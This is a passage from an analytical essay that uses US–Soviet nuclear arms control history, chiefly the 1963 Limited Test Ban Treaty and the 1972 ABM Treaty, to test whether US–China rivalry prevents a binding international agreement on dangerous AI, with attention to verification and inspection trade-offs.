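# US–Soviet Arms Control Treaties as a Test of the Claim That Rivalry Prevents a Binding AI Agreement

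## The race explanation and what the Cold War treaties can test

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* defines arms control as all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that makes war less likely, limits the violence if war comes, or reduces the political and economic burden of staying prepared. The definition comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, who proposed it in 1961. It includes limits on the number of missiles and rules about where troops may move, and it does not require the parties to trust or like each other.

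During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the Interim Agreement of 1972 from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Each was binding, meaning that the states accepted it in writing as an obligation under international law. A government can drop a joint statement or voluntary pledge without breaking any law.

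The United States and China had made no binding agreement to limit dangerous AI by December 2026. A common account, the race explanation, is that US–China rivalry is the main reason no binding international limit on dangerous AI exists. On this account, neither country will sign because whoever slows down loses the race. The Cold War treaties matter to this explanation because the United States and the Soviet Union were also bitter rivals, yet they signed limits on their nuclear weapons. At their peak, the two arsenals held more than 60,000 nuclear weapons, according to *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023).

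### The argument from China and the reply from history

In May 2025 an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI, the most capable models, if the risks became intolerable. Vance answered "I don't know" and gave his reason as a question: if America pauses, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes his answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, in which two adversaries may fail to make a deal that would benefit both because neither can be sure the other will keep its word.

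Other American leaders have made the point with less doubt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, June 2026). In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development because "China will overlap us" (Fox News, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). President Donald Trump put it as a slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites as part of an American race narrative.

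Johnson was objecting to a moratorium that Congress would impose on American developers alone. His objection could be sound without settling whether both countries should stop together, since a joint limit would also hold China back. Vance's question is closer to the problem a treaty has to solve. He did not know how China would behave, and an agreement that the United States could check would reduce that uncertainty.

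Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has cited the Cold War to answer the argument that rivalry with China prevents a binding AI agreement. In May 2026, before talks between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Sanders recalled that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had negotiated nuclear arms control "at the height of the Cold War" (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). In the same statement, he called for scientists to develop AI red lines, meaning AI behaviours or uses that states would agree to prohibit outright. Sanders (2026) returned to the example in a post on 20 September, urging Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, AI more capable than any human. He wrote that Reagan and Gorbachev made their agreement to prevent a nuclear war, and that "Trump and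 Xi must do the same" to keep AI under human control. Earlier that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill that would direct the US government to pursue such agreements (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

The example is a fair reply to anyone who thinks enemies cannot sign treaties, but "the height of the Cold War" fits the early 1960s better than 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union dissolved four years later. The treaty also dealt with one category of weapon that both sides already had and understood. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders is asking for would require two governments to forgo something whose military value neither can yet measure, and one success with missiles does not show that they would.

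### Why rivals find limits hard to accept

The race explanation draws on the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations that the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. One state arms to be safe. Its rival cannot tell defensive arming from preparation for an attack, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wants war. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to AI. Some writers think the first country to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and that possibility alone could set off an arms race, though Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on one.

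Proposals for restraint can add to the same suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate of advance, and Johnson and others refused a moratorium. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that Chinese experts had told the state newspaper Global Times that the two camps shared the aim of containing China. A state newspaper has its own reasons to print that view, but an American negotiator would have to expect views like it.

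Even when both sides would be better off with limits, Vaynman points out, each is tempted to gain an edge at any given moment, and it can often develop weapons in secret. A state that wrongly expects restraint from its enemy may suffer more than it would have spent on arming. A little arithmetic makes the problem plainer. Let G be what a state gains if both sides keep the limits instead of both building. Let L be what it loses if it keeps them and the other side achieves breakout, a fast or secret move beyond the limits that brings an advantage before anyone can respond. If p is the chance of that happening, signing is worthwhile only when

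(1 − p) × G > p × L.

If the loss would be ten times the gain, the state should sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below one in eleven, about 9 per cent. If it could detect a violation early enough to cut the loss to the size of the gain, it could accept any chance below one half. Rivalry raises the chance of cheating (p), and a technology that might decide the whole contest raises the loss (L). Whether the two together always outweigh the gain is an empirical question.

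Verification is the process of judging from collected evidence whether the other side is keeping an agreement. The prospect of detection may deter cheating, which lowers p, and early detection gives the victim time to respond, which lowers L. During the Cold War, much of the evidence came from national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring by satellite, radar or seismometer, which needs no access to the other side's territory. According to Kissinger and Allison, the superpowers agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance even while each was doing all it could to achieve superiority.

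Satellites cannot detect some facts, and to check those a state needs on-site inspection, in which inspectors from the other side or an international body work inside the country. For example, inspectors working under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, because a bomb needs much higher enrichment than a power station does.

Inspection also creates what Vaynman describes as a transparency–security trade-off, because access that proves compliance can reveal secrets useful to an enemy in a later war. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, raised this problem in February 1988 during planning for a further treaty with Moscow. He told colleagues that the United States would have to weigh its demands for intrusive inspections against what equally intrusive Soviet inspections would do to its own security. In the sum above, this exposure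 counts against signing. An agreement can therefore fail because its inspections are too weak to prove compliance, or because inspections strong enough to do so would reveal too much.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say the race prevents an agreement can mean different things, and the US–Soviet record bears on each differently.

In the *strong version*, rivalry alone is enough to stop two great powers that fear each other from accepting a binding limit on a technology that could decide the contest between them. If that were true, the United States and the Soviet Union would have agreed to no binding limits on important weapons between 1947 and 1991. Kissinger and Allison come near to this view when they write that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might turn against its survival. But their claim is about giving up a technology altogether,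 and the same essay lists treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited weapons that they kept. A cap on missiles would therefore refute the strong version but not their claim. Anyone who wants a ban on superintelligence, as Sanders does, has to answer their claim too.

In the *conditional version*, rivalry prevents an agreement only when something else is missing, such as a way to check compliance. Kissinger and Allison state this condition for nuclear weapons: "Where it was feasible to verify what the adversary was doing, constraints emerged." *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI, reports another condition. In it, Boudreaux and colleagues are cited as arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers had reached mutual vulnerability, meaning that each could destroy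 the other even after absorbing a first strike. If the conditional version is right, the US–Soviet record should be mixed, with treaties where the conditions held and deadlock where they did not, while the hostility stayed much the same. Because a historian can find some condition that preceded any treaty, the conditional version has content only if agreements also fail where its conditions are absent.

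According to the *pretext version*, governments do not want limits, for reasons of profit, ideology or domestic politics, and use the rival mainly to justify refusing them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction, that almost only Westerners promote its stronger forms, and that many of its promoters stand to gain from permissive rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, traces how officials and companies use the story against regulation at home, and argues that it reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle." One of Abiri's examples is OpenAI, which warned the US government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" while advising it on AI policy.

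If the pretext version held for the Cold War, opponents of arms control would have invoked the Soviet threat whether or not the United States could verify Soviet behaviour. Treaties would have followed changes in what leaders, armed services and weapons makers at home wanted. Once a president wanted a treaty, the rivalry would have stopped being an obstacle, even though the Soviet Union had not changed.

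Some of the objections to AI regulation that American leaders raised in September 2026 did not depend on rivalry with China. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reported that Vance called the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". That is a complaint about the companies' motives, and it would stand if China had no AI industry. Johnson thought that the companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi. But in the same days Vance also asked for rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026).

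Some evidence also suggests that rivalry with China is not purely a pretext. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites journalists who spoke on background with President Joe Biden's senior officials. The journalists recalled that, whatever those officials said in public, every conversation "came back to China." This is weak evidence of sincerity, because officials also choose what they tell reporters on background, but officials who used China only as a public excuse would have had less reason to dwell on it there. A politician can also benefit from an argument that is true, so the pretext version needs evidence that governments turned down limits they could have checked and that would have left them no worse off against the rival.

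### The Cold War in dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | The Soviet Union rejects the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis brings the two countries close to nuclear war |
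| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| May 1972 | Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement |
| December 1979 | Soviet troops invade Afghanistan |
| March 1983 | Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

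The rivalry was severe in this period. Kissinger and Allison write that at the time of the Cuban crisis, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even if the United States struck first and succeeded. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within a year.

### What one treaty can refute

The strong version is a universal claim, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. To count, an agreement must have been binding, the parties must still have been rivals when they signed it, and its limits must have stopped at least one of them from doing something it would otherwise have done. A defender of the strong version can argue that the four treaties fail these conditions, either because they came when hostility had eased or because they banned only what nobody wanted. A defender can also argue that AI is unlike missiles. That may well be right, but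 it abandons the strong version, because the obstacle is then some feature of the technology rather than rivalry by itself.

The same counterexample is consistent with the conditional version, whose supporters expect treaties wherever the conditions are met. It is also consistent with the pretext version, since a treaty may show only that two governments happened to want one that year. To tell these two versions apart, one has to look at whether each signature followed a change in verification methods and the military balance or a change in what the people in power wanted. Even if Sanders's example completely refutes the strong version, it is little evidence of how likely an AI treaty is, because the conditions that allowed the INF Treaty could all be missing for AI.

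Studying only the successes cannot identify those conditions, because failed proposals may have met them too. For example, even if satellites could check compliance in all four cases, that would not be enough to explain the agreements if a proposal that satellites could have checked equally well had failed. Arms control agreements are also rare. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states, and asks why there are so few when arms races cost so much. Hatz finds that research on AI and nuclear history already draws some of its most useful lessons from failures, above all the Baruch Plan.

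The Baruch Plan shows what was missing for an agreement when only the United States had the bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed in a different way. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then broke it, so the treaty would look like a success if judged only by its signatures.

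## The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. They had spent much of the previous five years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could not agree on how often foreign inspectors could enter the Soviet Union to look for underground tests, so they banned the kinds of test that a country could detect without inspections on foreign soil.

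### Fallout and the moratorium

Public pressure for a ban grew out of fallout, the radioactive dust that wind carries from a nuclear explosion. In 1954 Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. They also cite a later American government study that tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

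President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to halt nuclear testing partly to improve his country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally.

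Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to ask scientists from both sides whether anyone could police a test ban. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor called for an inspection. Even so, Eisenhower found the report sufficient and offered the next day to stop testing for a year if the others did the same. The three powers halted their tests that autumn and opened talks in Geneva on 31 October.

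By the spring of 1960 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were close to a treaty that would have banned all nuclear tests except small underground ones. They would have suspended those while their scientists worked on detection. Eisenhower and Khrushchev still had to settle the number of inspections, and they planned to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement in Paris disappeared.

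The moratorium was voluntary, and Khrushchev ended it during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The first new Soviet test took place on 1 September. President John F. Kennedy responded by resuming underground tests in the middle of that month and atmospheric tests the following April. He was not sure the decision was right, but explained it by saying of the first three Soviet explosions, "They had spit in our eye three times." Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, count a record 178 tests in 1962 by the four countries that then had the bomb.

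### Why seismometers could not settle the question

A nuclear explosion in the open air sends out sound waves, an electromagnetic pulse and radioactive debris, all of which can cross borders. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* describes an American network around the Soviet Union that could detect and identify an air burst of ten kilotons or more with 90 to 100 per cent reliability. The network was just as likely to detect an underground explosion of that size but could not identify it.

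Rock traps the debris from an underground nuclear test and muffles the sound, so a distant station detects only the shaking of the ground. Small earthquakes produce similar shaking, and the Soviet Union had many of them, especially around Tashkent in Central Asia and Kamchatka in the far east. A seismologist might be unable to tell whether a faint trace from either place came from an earthquake or a test. The strength of the trace also depended on the rock. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, discussed this in February 1963 with CIA director John McCone, whose notes are in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Foster thought the Soviet Union could hide explosions of up to one kiloton in granite, two in limestone, and ten to twenty in tuff, a soft volcanic rock.

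The problem had come to look much worse to the Americans after 1958, partly because of a mistake. Using data from American underground tests, the Air Force concluded that small earthquakes were far more common than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so inspectors would have many more tremors to check. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that about 1,715 tremors a year in the Soviet Union were as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. Unless inspectors visited all of them, he said, the chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons was negligible. The Soviet delegation correctly disputed the new figures. Burr and Montford recount that the Air Force's estimate was much too high, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

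The physicist Albert Latter, meanwhile, had worked out that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb inside a huge underground cavity. Less of the energy would reach the rock, and in theory a 100-kiloton explosion would look like half a kiloton. Hiding even ten kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. John McCloy, one of the government's disarmament advisers, thought the difficulties of digging it "almost insurmountable". But the theory held up, and opponents of a ban, such as the physicist Edward Teller, argued that hidden underground tests made a complete ban unworkable.

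By 1962 an American research programme called Vela had found that fewer Soviet tremors resembled explosions than officials had feared. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, reported an estimate that 100 unmanned seismic stations might cut the number of unidentified Soviet events from 75 a year to about 20. Adding more stations would not reduce that number further.

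### Three inspections or seven

The United States wanted on-site inspections of tremors that nobody could identify from a distance. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a veto over each visit. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested getting round the veto by agreeing in advance on a fixed number of visits a year. He gave no figure, but thought a small one would do because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". The two sides then argued about the number for four years.

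| Date | Soviet offer (inspections a year) | American and British request |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| Spring 1961 | 3 | 12 to 20 |
| November 1961 | none | 12 to 20 |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| April 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |
| 15 July 1963 | none | none, if the ban left out underground tests |

American officials proposed about 20 inspections a year, based on a rule of thumb that a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain strength should be inspected. They later lowered the number, partly because of the Vela research program and partly because they wanted a treaty.

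Khrushchev's offer of December 1962 rested partly on a misunderstanding. Soviet officials believed that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told them two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote back that he considered inspection unnecessary and had agreed to two or three only to reach an agreement. To him it must have looked as if he had accepted the American terms and Washington had then asked for more inspections.

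American officials had no single figure for how many inspections they needed. In February 1963 Foster expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union, thought intelligence could explain as many as half of them, and considered six inspections acceptable. Twelve days later the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted an estimate of about 60 events and thought six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test, according to notes in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). Kennedy had already authorised Foster to settle for five. The formal request on 1 April was for seven inspections and seven unmanned seismic stations, according to an official history at the LBJ Presidential Library (2025).

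A rough calculation gives an idea of what lay between three and seven. Suppose that 25 tremors a year remain unexplained and that six of them are secret tests. (Six is a plausible number, since the weapons laboratory at Livermore thought it would need six or eight tests to turn an experimental fusion bomb into even a limited weapon.) Suppose also that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. The chance that three visits all miss is

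19/25 × 18/24 × 17/23 ≈ 42 per cent.

With seven visits it falls to about 10 per cent. A single secret test would escape detection 88 per cent of the time with three visits and 72 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would improve on these odds by going to the most suspicious sites first, but would also do worse because a team could reach the right district and find nothing. Seismologists could not have told Kennedy whether a 10 per cent risk was tolerable and a 42 per cent risk was not, because that depended on how much harm a few hidden tests could do and on what he could persuade Congress to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) likewise calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

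Khrushchev thought national monitoring was enough, so every inspection was a disadvantage to him, with no benefit except the treaty itself. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." As evidence of the transparency–security trade-off, Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* cites a 1963 American government paper, which concluded that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would find targets for a first strike. The fear had some basis. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and in the autumn of 1962 the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who was passing military secrets to the West.

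Both leaders had little room to compromise. Senators from both parties complained that Kennedy's terms were already too soft, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, objected that the Soviet Union could still develop weapons through tests too small for seismometers to detect. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March that he "would add not a single one" to the inspections he had offered. He also wanted to fix the number of inspections before discussing procedures, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to know how an inspection would work before agreeing on a number. In April they wrote to Khrushchev that this had produced an impasse, and raised the idea of a quota spread over several years (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper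 report in Papers Past, gave the figure as 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

The negotiators were four inspections a year apart when they failed to agree on a complete test ban. Burr and Montford think other problems would have blocked a treaty even if the two sides had agreed on a number.

### Ten days in Moscow

The Cuban crisis had made both leaders more eager for an agreement. In the messages that ended it, Khrushchev proposed continuing to discuss a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy hoped that "as we step back from danger" they could make real progress. That winter, an argument over inspections eroded much of this goodwill. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War, announced new talks in Moscow, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Khrushchev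 called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The talks opened on 15 July in Khrushchev's office in the Kremlin, with Averell Harriman leading the American side and Lord Hailsham the British. Khrushchev told them at once that he would not accept any inspections, not even the two or three he had offered before. He said a ban in the other three environments "involved no inspection", and he was ready to sign one if the Americans and British were. Harriman agreed to discuss it. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that American assurances about spying reminded Khrushchev of a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman said the cat would behave if somebody stayed in the room, Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as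 soon as the man turned his head.

The ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater needed no inspectors because each side could already monitor it from outside the other's territory. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost immediately, and analysts could make a first estimate of its size before the other sensors had reported. The two sides could therefore rely on national technical means, and they no longer had to settle whether to allow three or seven on-site inspections a year.

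The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. The American draft allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and let a country withdraw if another country's tests threatened its security. The Soviet delegation disliked both provisions. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of State Department records, the Americans gave up peaceful explosions in exchange for the right to withdraw. They wanted that right mainly because China was about to become a nuclear power and did not intend to sign.

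### What each side wanted and what the Senate cost

Fallout was the motive both governments stated most openly. Khrushchev told Harriman that the ban would assure people that nobody was still contaminating the air. He also began the meeting by complaining about the burden of military spending, though he admitted that the treaty would not stop the arms race. Underground tests also cost more than tests in the open.

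Both governments also hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy had warned that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. He worried most about China, and the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. Khrushchev was also openly quarrelling with Mao Zedong by then, and Harriman guessed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China as the one country refusing to give up a kind of test that most of the world hated. China saw the treaty in much the same way and refused to sign it. France also refused.

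Some American officials saw the treaty as a way to win the arms race. In 1962 McNamara advised Kennedy that even a complete ban would probably favour the United States, because it was ahead in small, efficient warheads and both sides would have to stop testing. Burr and Montford recount that after negotiators agreed the text of the limited treaty, McNamara told the West German chancellor that it would secure an American lead in nuclear technology that Moscow could never overcome. The Joint Chiefs were less sure, because they thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs and that the treaty would prevent the United States from catching up.

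Kennedy needed the Chiefs, because a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate and their opposition would probably have sunk it. As late as April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing "in all environments". In August they came round, on conditions they set out in the Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They asked for four safeguards:

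- a large and continuous programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists
- the means to resume atmospheric testing at short notice
- better monitoring of other countries' tests

They were also satisfied that the United States could leave the treaty on 90 days' notice, and doubted that the Soviet Union could gain much by cheating in the atmosphere or under water, where the chance of detection was fairly high. They added that the treaty might help divide the Soviet Union from China. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. The third safeguard alone, a standing force of ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993.

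### What stopped and what went underground

| Period | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| 1953–58 | 231 in the atmosphere by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain |
| 1961–62 | More than 200, in all environments, by the United States and the Soviet Union |
| After the treaty | None in the atmosphere by the three original signatories, whose underground tests continued for about three more decades |
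| 1964–80 | 23 in the atmosphere by China, which did not sign |
| Mid-1960s to mid-1970s | 50 in the atmosphere by France, which did not sign |

The treaty did more for public health than for disarmament. The three signatories had set off an average of 38 atmospheric explosions a year between 1953 and 1958. They stopped atmospheric testing completely but continued to develop new weapons through underground tests. In August 1963, the month of the Senate hearings, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing for underground tests of higher yield.

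### Rivalry and a limit that outsiders could check

The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies when they signed the treaty. The Joint Chiefs supported it while warning that "militant Communism remains committed to the destruction of our society." The ban also stopped atmospheric tests, which both countries had conducted on a large scale the year before and the Chiefs had wanted to continue. The treaty is therefore a counterexample to the strong version of the race explanation, which holds that rivalry alone prevents a binding limit, unless relief after the Cuban crisis had temporarily suspended the rivalry.

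On the same afternoon, Khrushchev refused to ban underground tests on American terms and agreed to negotiate a ban on all other tests. The hostility was the same in both cases, but only the underground ban required inspectors, so this is the result the conditional version would predict. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the bans also differed in other ways. The public most wanted to end atmospheric tests, which caused fallout, and the generals could most easily accept that limit because both armed forces could do much of their important testing underground.

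Verification does not explain the treaty's timing either. In September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan offered a ban on atmospheric tests that relied on national monitoring alone. American sensors were already good enough to check compliance, but Khrushchev turned the offer down within a week. By July 1963 he had finished two large series of tests, told Harriman that there had been enough of them, and wanted an agreement he could use against China. To that extent the pretext version is right that treaties follow what leaders want. But Kennedy also wanted a complete ban, and kept asking for one until the day Khrushchev withdrew his last offer of inspections. He did not get it because he could not verify it on terms that Khrushchev would accept.

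Choosing a limit that each side could check from outside had a lasting drawback. Kimball and Boese argue that by ending the most visible and frightening tests, the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban. Diplomats did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996.

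## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972

The test ban did not limit missiles, and both countries kept building them while also working on ways to shoot down each other's missiles. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is a radar-guided interceptor that destroys an incoming warhead. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty in Moscow that barred both countries from defending their whole territory with ABMs, so each government was agreeing to leave most of its people open to nuclear attack by its main enemy.

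The United States and the Soviet Union were already vulnerable to each other's attacks before the treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, recounts that by 1963 Kennedy had realised that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. In a 1967 statement, now at the LBJ Presidential Library, an American official said that the United States could absorb any surprise attack and "strike back with sufficient power to destroy the attacker." The treaty was meant to preserve this mutual vulnerability, because many strategists thought that trying to end it would be more dangerous than accepting it.

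### Why a shield can make both sides less safe

To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that country A has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying one warhead, and that its enemy B has 1,000 warheads. If B fires them all, A stops about 80 and about 920 arrive. But if A strikes first and destroys 900 of B's warheads before launch, B can retaliate with only 100. A again stops about 80, so about 20 arrive.

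The same interceptors stop 8 per cent of an all-out attack and 80 per cent of a weakened retaliation, so a partial defence is most useful to the side that strikes first. B's generals can work this out too, so in a crisis they would have a reason to fire before A did, even if A had bought the interceptors only to protect its cities.

B can also build more warheads. Before A had a defence, 100 of B's warheads would have reached it after a surprise attack by A. To get 100 through again, B needs 180 to survive. If A can still destroy nine-tenths of B's force, B needs 1,800 warheads in total, 800 more than before. If B puts the new warheads on submarines that A cannot find, it needs only 80 more, and A is no safer despite having paid for 100 interceptors.

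Wu recounts in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that McNamara, still defence secretary under President Lyndon Johnson, believed the Soviet Union could cancel out any American defence by adding missiles that cost far less than the defence did. In the example, this is true of submarines but much less clearly true of missiles that A can destroy on the ground. The attacker's costs also fell once one missile could carry several warheads aimed at different targets (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs).

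American war planners responded to Soviet defences much as the theory predicts, by planning to open a nuclear war with massive strikes on the Soviet ABM sites (Unredacted, *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites*, 2017). The fear that a defence might support a first strike also had some basis. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest" because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate against an American first strike. Burr (2001) explains in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that Kissinger thought a president's nerve in a crisis might depend on how much damage the other side could do. By June 1972 Kissinger was telling Congress that a limit on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems."

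### Kosygin at Glassboro

By the end of 1966 Johnson was under pressure to build a national missile defence. *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a Department of Defense draft memorandum to him, listed the reasons: the Soviet Union was deploying long-range missiles faster than forecast, it had started to build an ABM system around Moscow, and China had tested a nuclear-armed missile. The initial investment would be $4 billion to $40 billion, according to *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), and a fully effective system would need better air defences and fallout shelters. Johnson continued development but put off a decision on deployment until he had tried to negotiate.

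Over lunch at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 June 1967, McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin had already said that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension, and he suspected that the Americans wanted to limit only defences. That afternoon he said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, as Read records in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. He thought this was a "commercial approach" to the problem.

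Two days later Johnson asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that he saw no real prospect of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East was unsettled, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. His suspicion was reasonable, because the United States still had the larger missile force and a limit on defences alone would have left that lead in place.

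The presentation may have made things worse. In August the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told his American counterpart, Llewellyn Thompson, that Johnson should have let McNamara speak to Kosygin privately. Thompson added, in a letter published by the National Security Archive (1967), that the lunch had ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin also hinted at a long debate inside the Soviet government, in which opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not answer.

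In July 1968 Johnson announced that Moscow had agreed to talks on both kinds of weapon. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed the talks, and the SALT negotiations opened in Helsinki in November 1969, under Nixon. By then the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was himself voicing concern that ABM systems were destabilising.

Sokov (2019), in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente*, thinks the Soviet leaders took some time to accept McNamara's reasoning but never abandoned it afterwards. They also had practical reasons to change their minds. CIA analysts noted in 1970 that Moscow had greatly scaled back its own system, probably because an attacker could overwhelm it or exhaust its interceptors. Wu puts more weight on Soviet fear that American technology might one day produce a defence good enough to cancel the Soviet deterrent. That fear gave Soviet leaders a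 strong reason to argue that defences were destabilising, whether or not they believed it. Historians have few Soviet records that could show whether they did, but Moscow was still defending the idea decades later, which supports Sokov's view.

### The Senate nearly stops Safeguard

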